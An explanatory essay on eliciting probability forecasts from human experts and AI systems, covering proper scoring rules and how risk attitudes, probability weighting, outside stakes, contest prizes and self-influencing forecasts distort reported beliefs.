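# Eliciting forecasts from human experts and AI systems when their decision model is unknown

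## What an elicitation mechanism assumes about the reporter

Belief elicitation means asking a person or an AI system how likely an event is, usually with a reward that depends on the answer and on whether the event happens. Economists elicit beliefs from laboratory volunteers, companies from hired experts, and forecasting tournaments from anyone who signs up. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use the same reward formulas in training. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued in 1926 and 1931 that introspection gives no direct access to degrees of belief, so they have to be measured by willingness to bet. This approach has had a problem from the start, because whether someone takes a bet depends on what they want as well as what they believe.

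The reporter is the person or AI system that gives the forecast. The designer is whoever chooses the question and the reward, then uses the answer.

### Beliefs, reports and scores

The reporter's belief, p, is the probability they assign to the event, and the report, r, is the number they give. A scoring rule is a formula S(r, x) that calculates the reward from the report and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to learn the reporter's belief. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) point out in *A Penny for Your Thoughts* that the belief's accuracy doesn't matter for this aim, so an honest reporter can still be badly wrong.

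A scoring rule is proper if the expected score, calculated with the reporter's own belief p, is highest when the report r equals p. It is strictly proper if the expected score is highest only then. A flat fee is proper but gives the reporter no incentive to report p. Some plausible rules are not proper, such as paying 1 minus the distance between the report and the outcome. Under this rule, a reporter with a belief of 0.6 expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from reporting 0.6 and 0.6 from reporting 1, so the rule rewards a false report. *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026), a set of lecture slides, shows that the best report under this linear rule is always 0 or 1, except at a belief of exactly one half.

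Squaring the distance repairs it. The quadratic score is 1 − (r − x)², a version of the score that Glenn Brier published in 1950, turned so that higher is better. Its expected value is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The reporter controls only the last term, which is zero at r = p and negative everywhere else, so the quadratic score is strictly proper for a reporter who maximises expected score. Misreporting lowers the expected score by the square of the gap between r and p. A report that is off by 0.05 loses only 0.0025 of a point on average.

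Leonard Savage gave a general description of all proper rules in 1971, and Healy builds up that description from bets. The designer might first offer a choice between $100 if the event happens and $100 if it doesn't. To a reporter who cares only about expected money and believes the event has probability p, the first bet is worth 100p and the second 100(1 − p). Plotted against p, these values form two straight lines that cross at 0.5, so the choice shows which side of 0.5 the belief is on. If the designer adds a sure $75, its flat line is the highest of the three between 0.25 and 0.75, so the choice now shows which of three ranges the belief is in. As the designer adds more bets, the upper edge of all the lines approaches a smooth convex curve G(p), and each line touches it at one point.

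A scoring rule is a menu of this kind. Reporting r picks the line that touches the curve at r. The height of that line at p = 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the payment if it doesn't. Savage showed that a rule is proper exactly when its lines are the tangents of a convex function (or supporting lines, where the curve has a kink), and strictly proper when the function is strictly convex. For the quadratic score, the curve is G(p) = 1 − p + p², and the tangent at r lies below the curve at p by (r − p)², the same term that appears in the proof. Other convex curves give other proper rules, including the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to the actual outcome.

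### A certain 75

These mechanisms depend on the reporter maximising expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how a risk-averse reporter can mislead the person paying for the forecast. Suppose an investor pays an analyst 100 times the quadratic score for a forecast of whether a project will succeed, and the analyst believes the probability of success is 0.75. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. An analyst who is risk-averse enough will prefer the certain 75, so the investor will receive a forecast of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

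Even mild caution can distort the analyst's report without moving it all the way to 0.5. A report of 0.70 pays 91 or 51, with an average of 81. This lowers the analyst's expected pay by 0.25 and narrows the gap between the good and the bad payment from 50 to 40. Because small departures from the truth reduce expected pay so little under this rule, a reporter with any ordinary dislike of risk will move the report toward 0.5. The size of the move depends on how strong that dislike is.

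The distorted report can lead the investor to the wrong decision. Suppose the project costs 60 and returns 100 if it succeeds. Under the analyst's real belief of 0.75, the project has an expected profit of 15 and is worth taking. Under the reported 0.5, it has an expected loss of 10, so the investor declines. Had the project cost 40 or 90, the investor would have made the same decision with either number. The distortion harms only users whose threshold for acting lies between the belief and the report. If the cost were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, three quarters of investors would lose nothing from this distortion, and the remaining quarter would lose 12.5 each on average.

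That comes to 3.125 per investor, which is 100 times half the squared gap between 0.75 and 0.5. Schlag and colleagues present a 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish that explains the match. A strictly proper score adds up the losses of users with different thresholds, and the quadratic score gives every threshold the same weight. A designer who knows the threshold in advance can therefore tell which distortions matter, and may not care about the rest.

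### One report, many beliefs

Undoing the distortion in a report requires knowing the reporter's preferences, but a single report reflects both beliefs and preferences and can't separate them. Here are four reporters who would all answer 0.75 under the investor's payment rule.

| Belief | What the reporter wants |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | The highest expected payment |
| 0.81 | The highest expected utility, where utility is the square root of the payment (a common way to write moderate risk aversion) |
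| 0.60 | The highest expected value, where money is worth twice as much if the event happens |
| 0.90 | The highest expected value, where money is worth a third as much if the event happens |

The last two rows follow from the proof above. If money is worth w times as much when the event happens, the reporter acts as though the odds were w times what they are, and the best report is wp / (wp + 1 − p). Economists call the general difficulty the identification problem. Manski (2004) writes in *Measuring Expectations* that, for economic data in general, observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations.

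More choices of the same kind do not help. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the proof, which takes a few lines. Let a reporter have belief p, and let money have utility u₁ if the event happens and u₀ if it doesn't. Take any other belief q strictly between 0 and 1. Multiply u₁ by p/q and u₀ by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Then

q · (p/q)u₁ + (1 − q) · ((1 − p)/(1 − q))u₀ = pu₁ + (1 − p)u₀,

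so every bet has the same expected utility as before. A reporter with belief q and the rescaled utilities would make every choice that the original reporter makes. A designer who watched both of them choose among all possible bets could not tell them apart.

Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she believes the probability that he will recover is 0.90. But she might well value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a probability of 0.75. Her decision about the policy is equally consistent with both figures.

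Savage's theory derives a unique probability from a person's choices by treating the value of money as the same in every state of the world. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this a tacit convention that the theory's axioms do not imply, and concludes that the resulting probabilities need not represent what the person believes. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage called this problem serious and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

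One reply is to define a person's belief as the number inferred from their bets under the convention. This definition is coherent, and it may be enough for predicting the same person's further bets. It doesn't help the investor, who wants the analyst's estimate of the project, because the number also reflects the analyst's feelings about money.

### What the designer has to assume

So a report reveals a belief only once the designer has assumed a decision model, meaning an account of what the reporter values and how the reporter combines values with beliefs when choosing what to say. If the reporter does not follow the assumed model, the model is misspecified, and the designer will read the wrong belief off the report without any warning sign in the report itself. A decision model for forecasting has at least four parts:

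- The reporter's attitude to risk. The proof for the quadratic score, paid in money, needs indifference to risk. A designer can't simply look up the right correction, either. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, warns that no single number sums up a person's risk preferences unless one first assumes a functional form, and that the form is probably wrong.
- The reporter's treatment of probabilities. The proof multiplies each payment by p or 1 − p. Some people act as though small chances were larger than they are, and some avoid bets whose odds they do not know.
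- Outside stakes, which are anything the reporter gains or loses from the outcome or the forecast apart from the score. The woman in Tsakas's example has an enormous one.
- The reporter's view of their own influence. Schlag and colleagues assume explicitly that the outcome does not depend on the report. An analyst whose gloomy forecast would lead the investor to starve the project of money is not in that position.

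Mechanisms differ in which of these assumptions they require. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) classifies the common mechanisms on this basis. Proper scoring rules that pay in money generally require the reporter to be risk-neutral and to have no stake in the event. Rules that pay in chances of winning a fixed prize don't require risk neutrality, but the reporter must still have no stake in the event.

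Liu and Saona prove that no single formula for paying fixed sums of money can elicit a probability from reporters with every attitude to risk. They consider reporters with exponential utility, a standard model in which one parameter sets the degree of risk aversion. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, only two kinds of rule stay proper for all values of that parameter. One pays the same whatever the report. The other pays a high amount if the outcome that the reporter called more likely happens, and a low amount if it does not. Under the second rule, an analyst who believes the probability of success is 0.75 earns as much from reporting 0.6 or 0.9 as from reporting 0.75, so the investor learns only that the analyst thinks success is more likely than not. To elicit a probability, the designer must know something about the reporter or pay in something other than fixed sums of money.

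### Who the reporters are

Most of the theory is written with paid experts in mind. A proper scoring rule gives the expert a reason to report what they know honestly, but it may still pay too little to make the research worth doing.

Tournament forecasters answer many questions for points, and sometimes for money. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the human entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026 shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, so each entrant's pay also depended on everyone else's score. AI systems took first, second and fifth place. In a contest Metaculus runs between its professional forecasters and AI bots, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).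 A designer who wants good forecasts now has good reason to ask both humans and AI systems, but the assumptions above were worked out only for humans.

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a language model, with an optimiser adjusting the model so that higher-scoring forecasts become more likely. A prompt can also tell the model how its answer will be scored, with no payment attached. Both cases differ from that of a human analyst who is paid according to the score, and whether the model maximises anything in either case, and if so what, is an empirical question.

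A proper scoring rule determines only which report is best for a given belief, and a finite amount of training under such a rule need not produce a model that gives that report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, under five strictly proper rules on about 7,000 questions drawn from news events. In theory all five rules reward the same honest report, but the resulting forecasters differed. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.043 after training on the logarithmic score and 0.095 after training on a rule that puts most of its weight on probabilities near one half, compared with 0.110 for the untrained model. The main comparison rests on one training run per rule, so the exact ranking may not hold up.

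## How risk attitudes and probability weighting shift a report

Under the quadratic score, a cautious analyst with a belief of 0.75 can report 0.5 and receive a certain 75, report the honest 0.75, or report anything in between. An intermediate report usually suits the analyst better than either end, and the best one depends on how the analyst values money and weights probabilities.

### The distortion formula

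Suppose the reporter maximises expected utility. A payment of z is worth u(z) to them, and they multiply each u(z) by its probability. Under the quadratic score, the payment is S(r, 1) = 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and S(r, 0) = 1 − r² if it doesn't. Raising the report r by a tiny amount adds 2(1 − r) times that amount to the first payment and takes 2r times it from the second. At the best report the expected gain and the expected loss balance:

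p · 2(1 − r) · u′(S(r, 1)) = (1 − p) · 2r · u′(S(r, 0)).

Here u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little extra money on top of a given payment. Rearranging gives

r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × u′(S(r, 1)) / u′(S(r, 0)).

The odds in the report equal the odds in the belief multiplied by a ratio of marginal utilities: the value of extra money if the event happens, divided by its value if it doesn't. For a risk-neutral reporter, extra money is always worth the same, so the ratio is 1 and the report equals the belief. For a risk-averse reporter, extra money is worth less on top of a large payment than on top of a small one. A report above 0.5 pays more if the event happens, so the ratio is below 1 and the report is lower than the belief. For reports below 0.5, the ratio is above 1 and the report is higher than the belief.

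Exponential utility, u(z) = −e^(−θz), makes the formula easy to use. Economists also call it constant absolute risk aversion, because adding the same sum to every payment changes none of the reporter's choices. The ratio becomes e raised to −θ times the gap between the two payments, and under the quadratic score that gap is 2r − 1. Taking logarithms, and writing logit(p) for ln(p / (1 − p)), gives

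logit(r) = logit(p) − θ(2r − 1).

The report appears on both sides of the equation, so it must be solved numerically. Suppose a coin toss pays 100 or nothing, and θ is measured in units of 100. A reporter with θ = 0.5 values the toss at 44, one with θ = 1 at 38, and one with θ = 2 at 28.

| Belief | Report if θ = 0.5 | Report if θ = 1 | Report if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
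| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

With θ = 2, the analyst who believes 0.75 reports 0.64. This lowers expected pay by 1.3, from 81.25, and narrows the gap between the good and the bad payment from 50 to 27. The distortion at a belief of 0.95 is about the same size, but it may matter more to the investor because it makes a 1 in 20 chance of failure look like 1 in 6.

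An analyst prefers the certain 75 to the honest report only when θ is above about 2.3, and even at that θ a report of 0.63 is better than both. Under expected utility, a report of exactly 0.5 is best only if the belief is also 0.5. At r = 0.5 the two payments are equal, so marginal utility is the same for both outcomes, and a small move towards the belief always raises expected utility.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, derive the same odds formula for any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the outcomes alike, not just the quadratic score. They prove that with two outcomes every risk-averse reporter shades their report towards 0.5, except at beliefs of 0, 0.5 and 1, and that more risk aversion means more shading. Under the logarithmic score, a reporter with u(z) = −e^(−z) reports the square root of the odds they believe. A belief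 of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes a report of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1).

They also point out that the linear rule becomes truthful for a reporter with logarithmic utility. A reporter who believes the event has probability p and reports r receives r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. Their expected utility is p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is the expected logarithmic score, so their best report is r = p.

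Shading can also make an overconfident reporter look well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the reporter predicts. If a reporter with θ = 2 believes 0.95 about events that happen 83% of the time, the reports will match the observed frequencies almost perfectly. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest that something like this may explain why players seemed well calibrated in experiments where they predicted each other's moves.

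### More than two outcomes

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that a risk-averse reporter ranks outcomes in the order they believe but reports probabilities whose ratios are closer to 1. In their example, a reporter with u(z) = −e^(−z) faces the logarithmic score and believes the probabilities are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. The report is proportional to the square roots of these numbers, which gives 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51. The first probability rises from below one third to above it, so with three or more outcomes, risk aversion can move a probability past an equal share.

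This can lead the designer to choose an option that is worse by the reporter's own beliefs. Suppose a firm can fund only one of two projects. Each may end in a large success, a small success or failure, and the firm earns the same profit from either size of success. The forecaster considers the three outcomes equally likely for project A, so the chance of profit is 0.67. For project B, the forecaster assigns 0.70 to a large success, 0.01 to a small success and 0.29 to failure, so the chance of profit is 0.71. The report on A matches the forecaster's beliefs, because compression leaves equal probabilities unchanged. On B, the same square-root compression moves probability from the large success to the other two outcomes, and the reported chance of profit falls to 0.63. The firm therefore picks A, although the forecaster believes B is more likely to earn the same profit.

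Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller use a case of this kind to prove that the danger exists for every risk-averse reporter and a broad class of proper rules. They note that it disappears when there are only two outcomes, because the report always rises with the belief. But this protects only comparisons between reports by the same person under the same rule. If the forecaster believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success but reports 0.64, and the firm compares that report with an alternative known to succeed 70% of the time, the firm will again choose the worse option.

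How the designer divides up the question also affects the report. A reporter who considers three outcomes equally likely answers honestly when asked about all three together. Asked about each outcome separately under the quadratic score, with θ = 2, the same reporter answers about 0.41 each time, and the answers add up to about 1.24. But asking about all three together can also cause distortion. If the reporter's beliefs are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, they distort their answer to the three-way question but answer honestly when asked only whether the first outcome will happen.

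### Decision weights

So far the reporter has multiplied utilities by the probabilities they believe. Many people don't seem to do this, even when they know the odds. *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) uses a model that covers most alternatives to expected utility for bets with two non-negative payments. The reporter gives the better payment a decision weight W, which depends on the event that brings it, and gives the worse payment a weight of 1 − W. A pessimist gives the better payment less weight than its probability. If W always equals the probability, the model reduces to expected utility.

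For any report above 0.5, the better payment comes when the event happens, so the algebra is the same as before with W(event) in place of p. If utility is linear, the ratio of marginal utilities is 1 and the best report is W(event), which is a decision weight and not the belief the designer wanted. Adjusting the payments to cancel a curved utility function would still leave W in the report.

Kothiyal and colleagues use w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65) as one example of a weighting function. A reporter with this function and linear utility reports 0.64 for a belief of 0.75 and 0.86 for a belief of 0.95. The risk-averse reporter with θ = 2 also reports 0.64 for a belief of 0.75, so an analyst can't tell from that report whether risk aversion or probability weighting caused the shift.

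The two reporters behave differently near one half. Suppose the belief is 0.55. The function gives the event a weight of 0.49 and its complement, which has a probability of 0.45, a weight of 0.42. The weights add up to less than 1 because the reporter underweights whichever outcome brings the better payment. Now start from a report of 0.5, which pays 0.75 either way, and consider a tiny step of size ε in each direction:

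- Moving up gains ε if the event happens and loses ε if it doesn't. The event now brings the better payment, so the reporter values the move at 0.49ε − 0.51ε, which is negative.
- Moving down gains ε if the event doesn't happen and loses ε if it does. The complement now brings the better payment, so the reporter values the move at 0.42ε − 0.58ε, which is also negative.

Moving the report up or down from 0.5 looks bad, so the best report is exactly 0.5. This is true whenever both weights are below one half, which for this function happens at beliefs from about 0.43 to 0.57. A concave utility function doesn't change this range, because the two payments are equal at a report of 0.5 and so have the same marginal utility.

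No correction applied afterwards can separate beliefs that all produce the same report. Kothiyal and colleagues note that a large share of reports in experiments are exactly 0.5, and argue that so many beliefs are unlikely to be exactly that value. They propose adding a constant to the payment if the event happens, large enough that the event always brings the better payment. The same weight W(event) then applies at every report, so a range of beliefs no longer produces the same report. The designer still has to convert the weight back into a belief.

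### Loss aversion and risk seeking

Loss aversion can also produce reports of exactly 0.5. A loss-averse reporter judges each payment against a reference point and feels a shortfall more strongly than a gain of the same size. Payments under the quadratic score are never negative, so loss aversion matters only if the reporter treats a payment below the reference point as a loss. A reporter who knows that reporting 0.5 guarantees a payment of 0.75 might well see any smaller payment that way.

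Suppose shortfalls from 0.75 count λ times as much as gains, and the reporter is otherwise risk-neutral. Reporting slightly above 0.5 is then worthwhile only if p > λ(1 − p), or equivalently p > λ / (1 + λ). If losses count double, the reporter says 0.5 for every belief between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, the reporter moves the odds toward even by a factor of λ, reporting 0.60 for a belief of 0.75 and 0.90 for a belief of 0.95. A cluster of reports at 0.5 is therefore evidence against expected utility as the only cause of the distortion, but it doesn't show whether probability weighting or loss aversion produced it.

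Risk seeking has the opposite effect. A risk-seeking reporter values extra money more when it comes on top of a large payment, so the ratio in the distortion formula is above 1 for reports above 0.5, and the reporter exaggerates. With θ = −1, a belief of 0.75 becomes a report of 0.86. Armantier and Treich (2010) observe in *Eliciting Beliefs* that risk lovers report more extreme probabilities under every standard proper rule.

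Strong risk seeking can even make a reporter with no opinion look confident. Kothiyal and colleagues give the example of a reporter with u(z) = e^(2.5z) who considers the event exactly as likely as not. This reporter dislikes the certain payoff from reporting 0.5 and does best by reporting either 0.14 or 0.86, so the designer learns nothing about the event from which of the two is reported.

### A general description of the best report

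Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper scoring rules with general preferences*, give a single characterisation of the best report that covers all the risk-averse cases above and a much wider class of reporters, including some who have no single probability in mind. The reporter must prefer more money to less, have preferences without sudden jumps, and never consider the average of two equally good payment plans worse than either plan. The last condition excludes risk seekers.

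A graph shows why the result holds. Each possible report is a point, with the payment if the event happens on one axis and the payment if it doesn't on the other. For a strictly proper rule, these points form a curve that bulges outwards, and its slope at the point for r gives the odds r to 1 − r. The reporter picks the point where this curve touches the highest indifference curve they can reach, a line joining pairs of payments they like equally. The two curves have the same slope there, so the reported odds are those at which the reporter would neither accept nor offer a tiny extra bet, given what the score already pays them. For an expected-utility maximiser, these are the odds they believe, adjusted by marginal utilities as in the distortion formula.

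The same point is also the solution to a minimisation problem, which is often easier to work with. Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, an earlier version of the work, treat each candidate report as a set of prices. The reporter gets a budget equal to G(r), the expected score of an honest risk-neutral reporter with belief r, and buys the best payment plan they can afford. The best report is the one at which they could buy the least utility. For exponential utility, this means minimising

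G(r) + (1/θ) · [r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The term in brackets is the relative entropy, which measures how far r is from p and is zero when the report is honest. Under the quadratic score, G(r) = 1 − r + r² is lowest at 0.5, which pulls the report towards 0.5. Greater risk aversion reduces the weight on relative entropy, so the report moves closer to 0.5. Setting the derivative to zero again gives logit(r) = logit(p) − θ(2r − 1).

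Some reporters consider a range of probabilities possible and judge each bet by the probability in that range that is least favorable to it. Their best report is the probability in the range with the lowest G. Under the quadratic score, this is the probability closest to 0.5.

Chambers and colleagues also show that the quadratic score minimises deviations from the truth for two standard families of preferences, constant absolute and constant relative risk aversion. A short argument supports this result for exponential utility and symmetric rules. The penalty for a small misreport depends on the curvature of G at the belief, and the gap between the two payments is the slope of G at the report. For the quadratic score, G has the same curvature everywhere. Any symmetric rule that penalises small misreports at least as heavily as the quadratic score at every belief must have at least as much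 curvature everywhere. Its payment gap at a given report, and therefore the shading, is then at least as large. A designer who expects exponential utility therefore has a good reason to choose the quadratic score, but the distortions in the table remain.

### Paying less

A common suggestion is to keep payments small, because any smooth utility function is nearly straight over a short enough range. This works for exponential utility. As Liu and Saona explain, θ is proportional to the range of payments, so someone with θ = 2 when the top payment is $100 has θ = 0.2 when it is $10. Chambers and colleagues prove that if the designer can bound reporters' risk aversion, small enough payments will keep every misreport within any chosen tolerance. Under the quadratic score, the shift is never more than about 0.096 times θ, so the designer would have to cut the top payment from $100 to about $5 to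 keep the first reporter's answers within 0.01 of the truth.

At that level the reporter has little reason to think hard. A report that is off by 0.1 costs 5 cents on average, and research adds little to expected pay. Suppose the analyst is risk-neutral, starts at 0.5, and could do research that would move the belief to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chances. The research raises expected pay by $6.25 when the top payment is $100 and by 31 cents when it is $5, for the same amount of work.

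Greater risk aversion can either raise or lower the incentive to do research. Liu and Saona consider the same research under a rule that pays 1 for naming the likelier outcome correctly and nothing otherwise. The most an analyst would pay for the research rises from 0.25 with no risk aversion (θ = 0) to about 0.263 at θ = 0.69, but falls towards zero as θ becomes very large.

For other utility functions, smaller payments may not reduce the distortion. Armantier and Treich show that the effect depends on relative risk aversion, which measures the dislike of gambles that are a fixed proportion of the payment. If relative risk aversion is constant, as with square-root utility, scaling the payments does not change the report. An expert with square-root utility who believes 0.81 reports 0.75 whether the top payment is $100 or $1. If relative risk aversion falls as payments rise, cutting payments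 makes the distortion worse. In their experiment in Burkina Faso, reports were more biased when payments were ten times as high, while a flat fee produced less biased but noisier reports.

Armantier and Treich reconcile this with the older result that reports become truthful as payments approach zero. That result applies to a reporter who values the payment as an addition to existing wealth. Such a reporter would hardly distort at ordinary stakes. With logarithmic utility and $50,000 of existing wealth, θ is about 0.002 for a top payment of $100, and no report would move by more than 0.0002. A visible distortion at $100 therefore suggests that the reporter is judging the payment by itself, in which case the older result does not imply that a smaller payment will reduce the distortion.

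Smaller payments also don't remove the other causes of distortion. Decision weights depend on the event and on which outcome pays more, and a loss that counts twice as much as an equal gain at $100 may still do so at $1. A reporter with the weighting function above and a belief of 0.55 will report 0.5 whether the stakes are $100 or $1.

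## How interests outside the score shift a report

Many forecasters care about something besides the payment for the forecast, such as which decision the client makes, who wins the contest or whether the event happens. These interests can give even a risk-neutral forecaster a reason to misreport.

### A stake in the decision

A mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the probability of rain before choosing where to hold a ceremony. The park is free, but rain there would cost the town $1,000. A banquet hall costs $400, so the mayor rents it if the forecast is 0.4 or higher. The hall's owner is the forecaster's cousin and will pay the forecaster $4 if the mayor rents the hall. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) uses this story, without the numbers, to study experts who care what their client decides.

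Suppose the mayor pays 100 times the quadratic score and the forecaster believes 0.3. Reporting 0.4 lowers the expected score payment by $1 but earns a $4 kickback. Reporting 0.4 is worthwhile for any belief between 0.2 and 0.4. At a belief just above 0.2, the park's expected cost is about $200 and the hall costs $400, so the $4 kickback can cost the town almost $200.

Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the expert's stake from the score. If the report r leads to decision d(r), and the expert gains b(d, x) from decision d when the outcome is x, the designer pays

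C(r, x) = S(r, x) − b(d(r), x).

The expert's total gain is then S(r, x), an ordinary proper score. Boutilier proves that every proper payment rule for such an expert has this form. The mayor only has to promise to subtract $4 if the town rents the hall, and does not have to reveal the threshold beforehand.

A large stake makes this remedy expensive. If the kickback were $200, the payment would be negative whenever the mayor rented the hall, and the forecaster might refuse to take part. The mayor could add a constant to every payment, but it might have to be as much as $125, because a forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway can get $200 by staying silent, while the expected score for an honest report can be as low as $75. To ensure that an expert takes part, a designer must generally make the expert's expected total at least as high as the value of their favourite decision.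 Boutilier therefore advises designers to choose experts whose stakes are small or whose interests match their own.

The designer also has to know the stake. Suppose the mayor knows each possible stake only to within a range of width δ, and always subtracts the midpoint of the range. The forecaster can then gain at most δ by changing the decision. Under k times the quadratic score, a misreport costs k(r − p)², so the forecaster will never move the report by more than √(δ/k). If the advantage of one decision over the other changes by D per unit of probability, the designer loses at most

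D × √(δ/k).

For the mayor, D is 1,000 and k is 100, so $1 of uncertainty about the stake can cost the town up to $100. Boutilier proves a version for any number of outcomes and decisions. The bound on the expert's gain doubles if the designer's estimates can be too high for one decision and too low for another.

Because of the square root, cutting the possible loss to a tenth would require a payment 100 times as large. Boutilier suggests a cheaper approach. Only misreports that cross a decision threshold hurt the designer, so the penalties need to be steep only near thresholds. The mayor could offer a single choice between $40 for certain and $100 if it rains. A wrong choice costs the forecaster, in expectation, $100 times the distance between the belief and 0.4. With the same $1 of uncertainty, only beliefs within 0.01 of the threshold can now lead to the wrong decision. The town loses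 at most $10, although the mayor learns less about the probability of rain.

### When only the top score wins

Suppose two contestants forecast a single event, the higher quadratic score takes the prize, and a coin toss breaks ties. One contestant reports 0.7, and the other also believes the probability is 0.7. If the second contestant reports 0.7, they tie and each has an even chance of the prize. If the second contestant reports 0.71 instead, they win whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of the prize to 0.7. The exaggeration lowers their expected score by only 0.0001.

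Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of a contestant who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and faces a rival reporting 0.9. An honest report gives the contestant a 0.2 chance of winning, while a report above 0.9 gives a 0.8 chance. They also quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball results on the data science platform Kaggle. Landgraf modelled the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. Sempere (2020), in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, points out that aiming to finish among the top few also conflicts with aiming for accuracy on platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open.

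In a large contest, the incentive to exaggerate can push every entry to 0 or 1. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) analyses what happens when each contestant responds optimally to the others. When enough contestants follow the same strategy, each one in effect draws a possible set of results at random, with roughly the true probabilities, and submits it as certain. For a single event with probability 0.7, about 70% of contestants would report 1 and the rest 0. The average entry would still be close to 0.7, but the winning entry would reflect only luck.

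Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a long series of questions need not make honesty the best strategy, though organisers often hope it will, because a strong forecaster may want to protect a lead. In their example, one contestant knows that the more likely outcome of every question has a probability of 0.9, while the others know nothing and report 0.5. Reporting 0.9 each time beats the others only if the more likely outcome happens on more than 70% of the questions. Reporting 0.7 lowers that threshold to 60%. With 32 or more questions, reporting 0.7 throughout is better for the informed contestant than any set of reports close to the truth.

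The gain in this example is tiny, because with 32 questions honest reports already win about 99.9% of the time. But the prize doesn't depend on the margin of victory, so the contestant loses nothing by hedging, and the organiser receives forecasts that are off by 0.2. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will report approximately what they believe if both think they can win and are unsure enough about the outcomes and each other's reports.

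The Metaculus Cup divides its prize in proportion to scores. Witkowski and colleagues explain that this introduces a new bias, because the total score depends on the outcome. Suppose two contestants split a prize in proportion to their quadratic scores on one question, both believe the probability is 0.9, and one reports 0.9. If the event doesn't happen, this honest contestant scores only 0.19, so each point the other contestant earns is worth a larger share of the prize. The other contestant therefore does best by reporting about 0.79.

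Their own mechanism compares scores by subtraction. With n contestants, contestant i wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − the average score of the others).

The scores lie between 0 and 1, so these probabilities are never negative, and they add up to 1. A contestant cannot change the others' scores, so they can raise their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score. Against a rival who reports 0.7, a contestant who believes 0.7 has a chance of exactly one half if they report honestly and slightly less if they report 0.71.

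This lottery gives the best forecaster little advantage in a large field. With n contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 2% when n is 100. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 1. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as contestants don't think that information about one question is relevant to another.

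Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must pick its winner partly at random if honesty is to be strictly best whatever the other contestants do. But organisers dislike lotteries, and Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no meaningful competition that had used one of these randomised mechanisms. They propose scoring each contestant against the combination of the other contestants' forecasts that best fits the outcomes, instead of against the outcomes themselves. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happened, someone who had reported 0.06 might then be compared with 0.04 instead of 1, and so would lose little. In tests on real forecasting data, this method predicted contestants' later accuracy better than ordinary scoring did. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when the contest scores forecasts against the true probabilities,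 but they have no such proof for their method.

### Forecasts that change the event

A published forecast can affect the event it is about. Suppose that publishing a report of q gives a project a probability of success of 0.3 + 0.5q, because optimistic forecasts attract investors. Only a report of 0.6 is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the probability of success after publication. Its expected quadratic score is 0.76. A report of 1 raises the probability of success to 0.8, so it is 0.2 too high, yet its expected score is 0.8. The expected score for a report of q is 0.7 + 0.1q, which increases with the report.

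The expected quadratic score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², where p is now the probability after publication. The middle term penalises unpredictable events, and this reporter, unlike an ordinary one, can change it because the report affects p. Moving the report from 0.6 to 1 loses 0.04 in accuracy but gains 0.08 by making the outcome more predictable.

A reporter that ignores its own influence instead moves toward 0.6, halving the remaining distance with each new report. If it starts at 0.5, it finds that the probability is 0.55 and reports that next, then 0.575, and so on.

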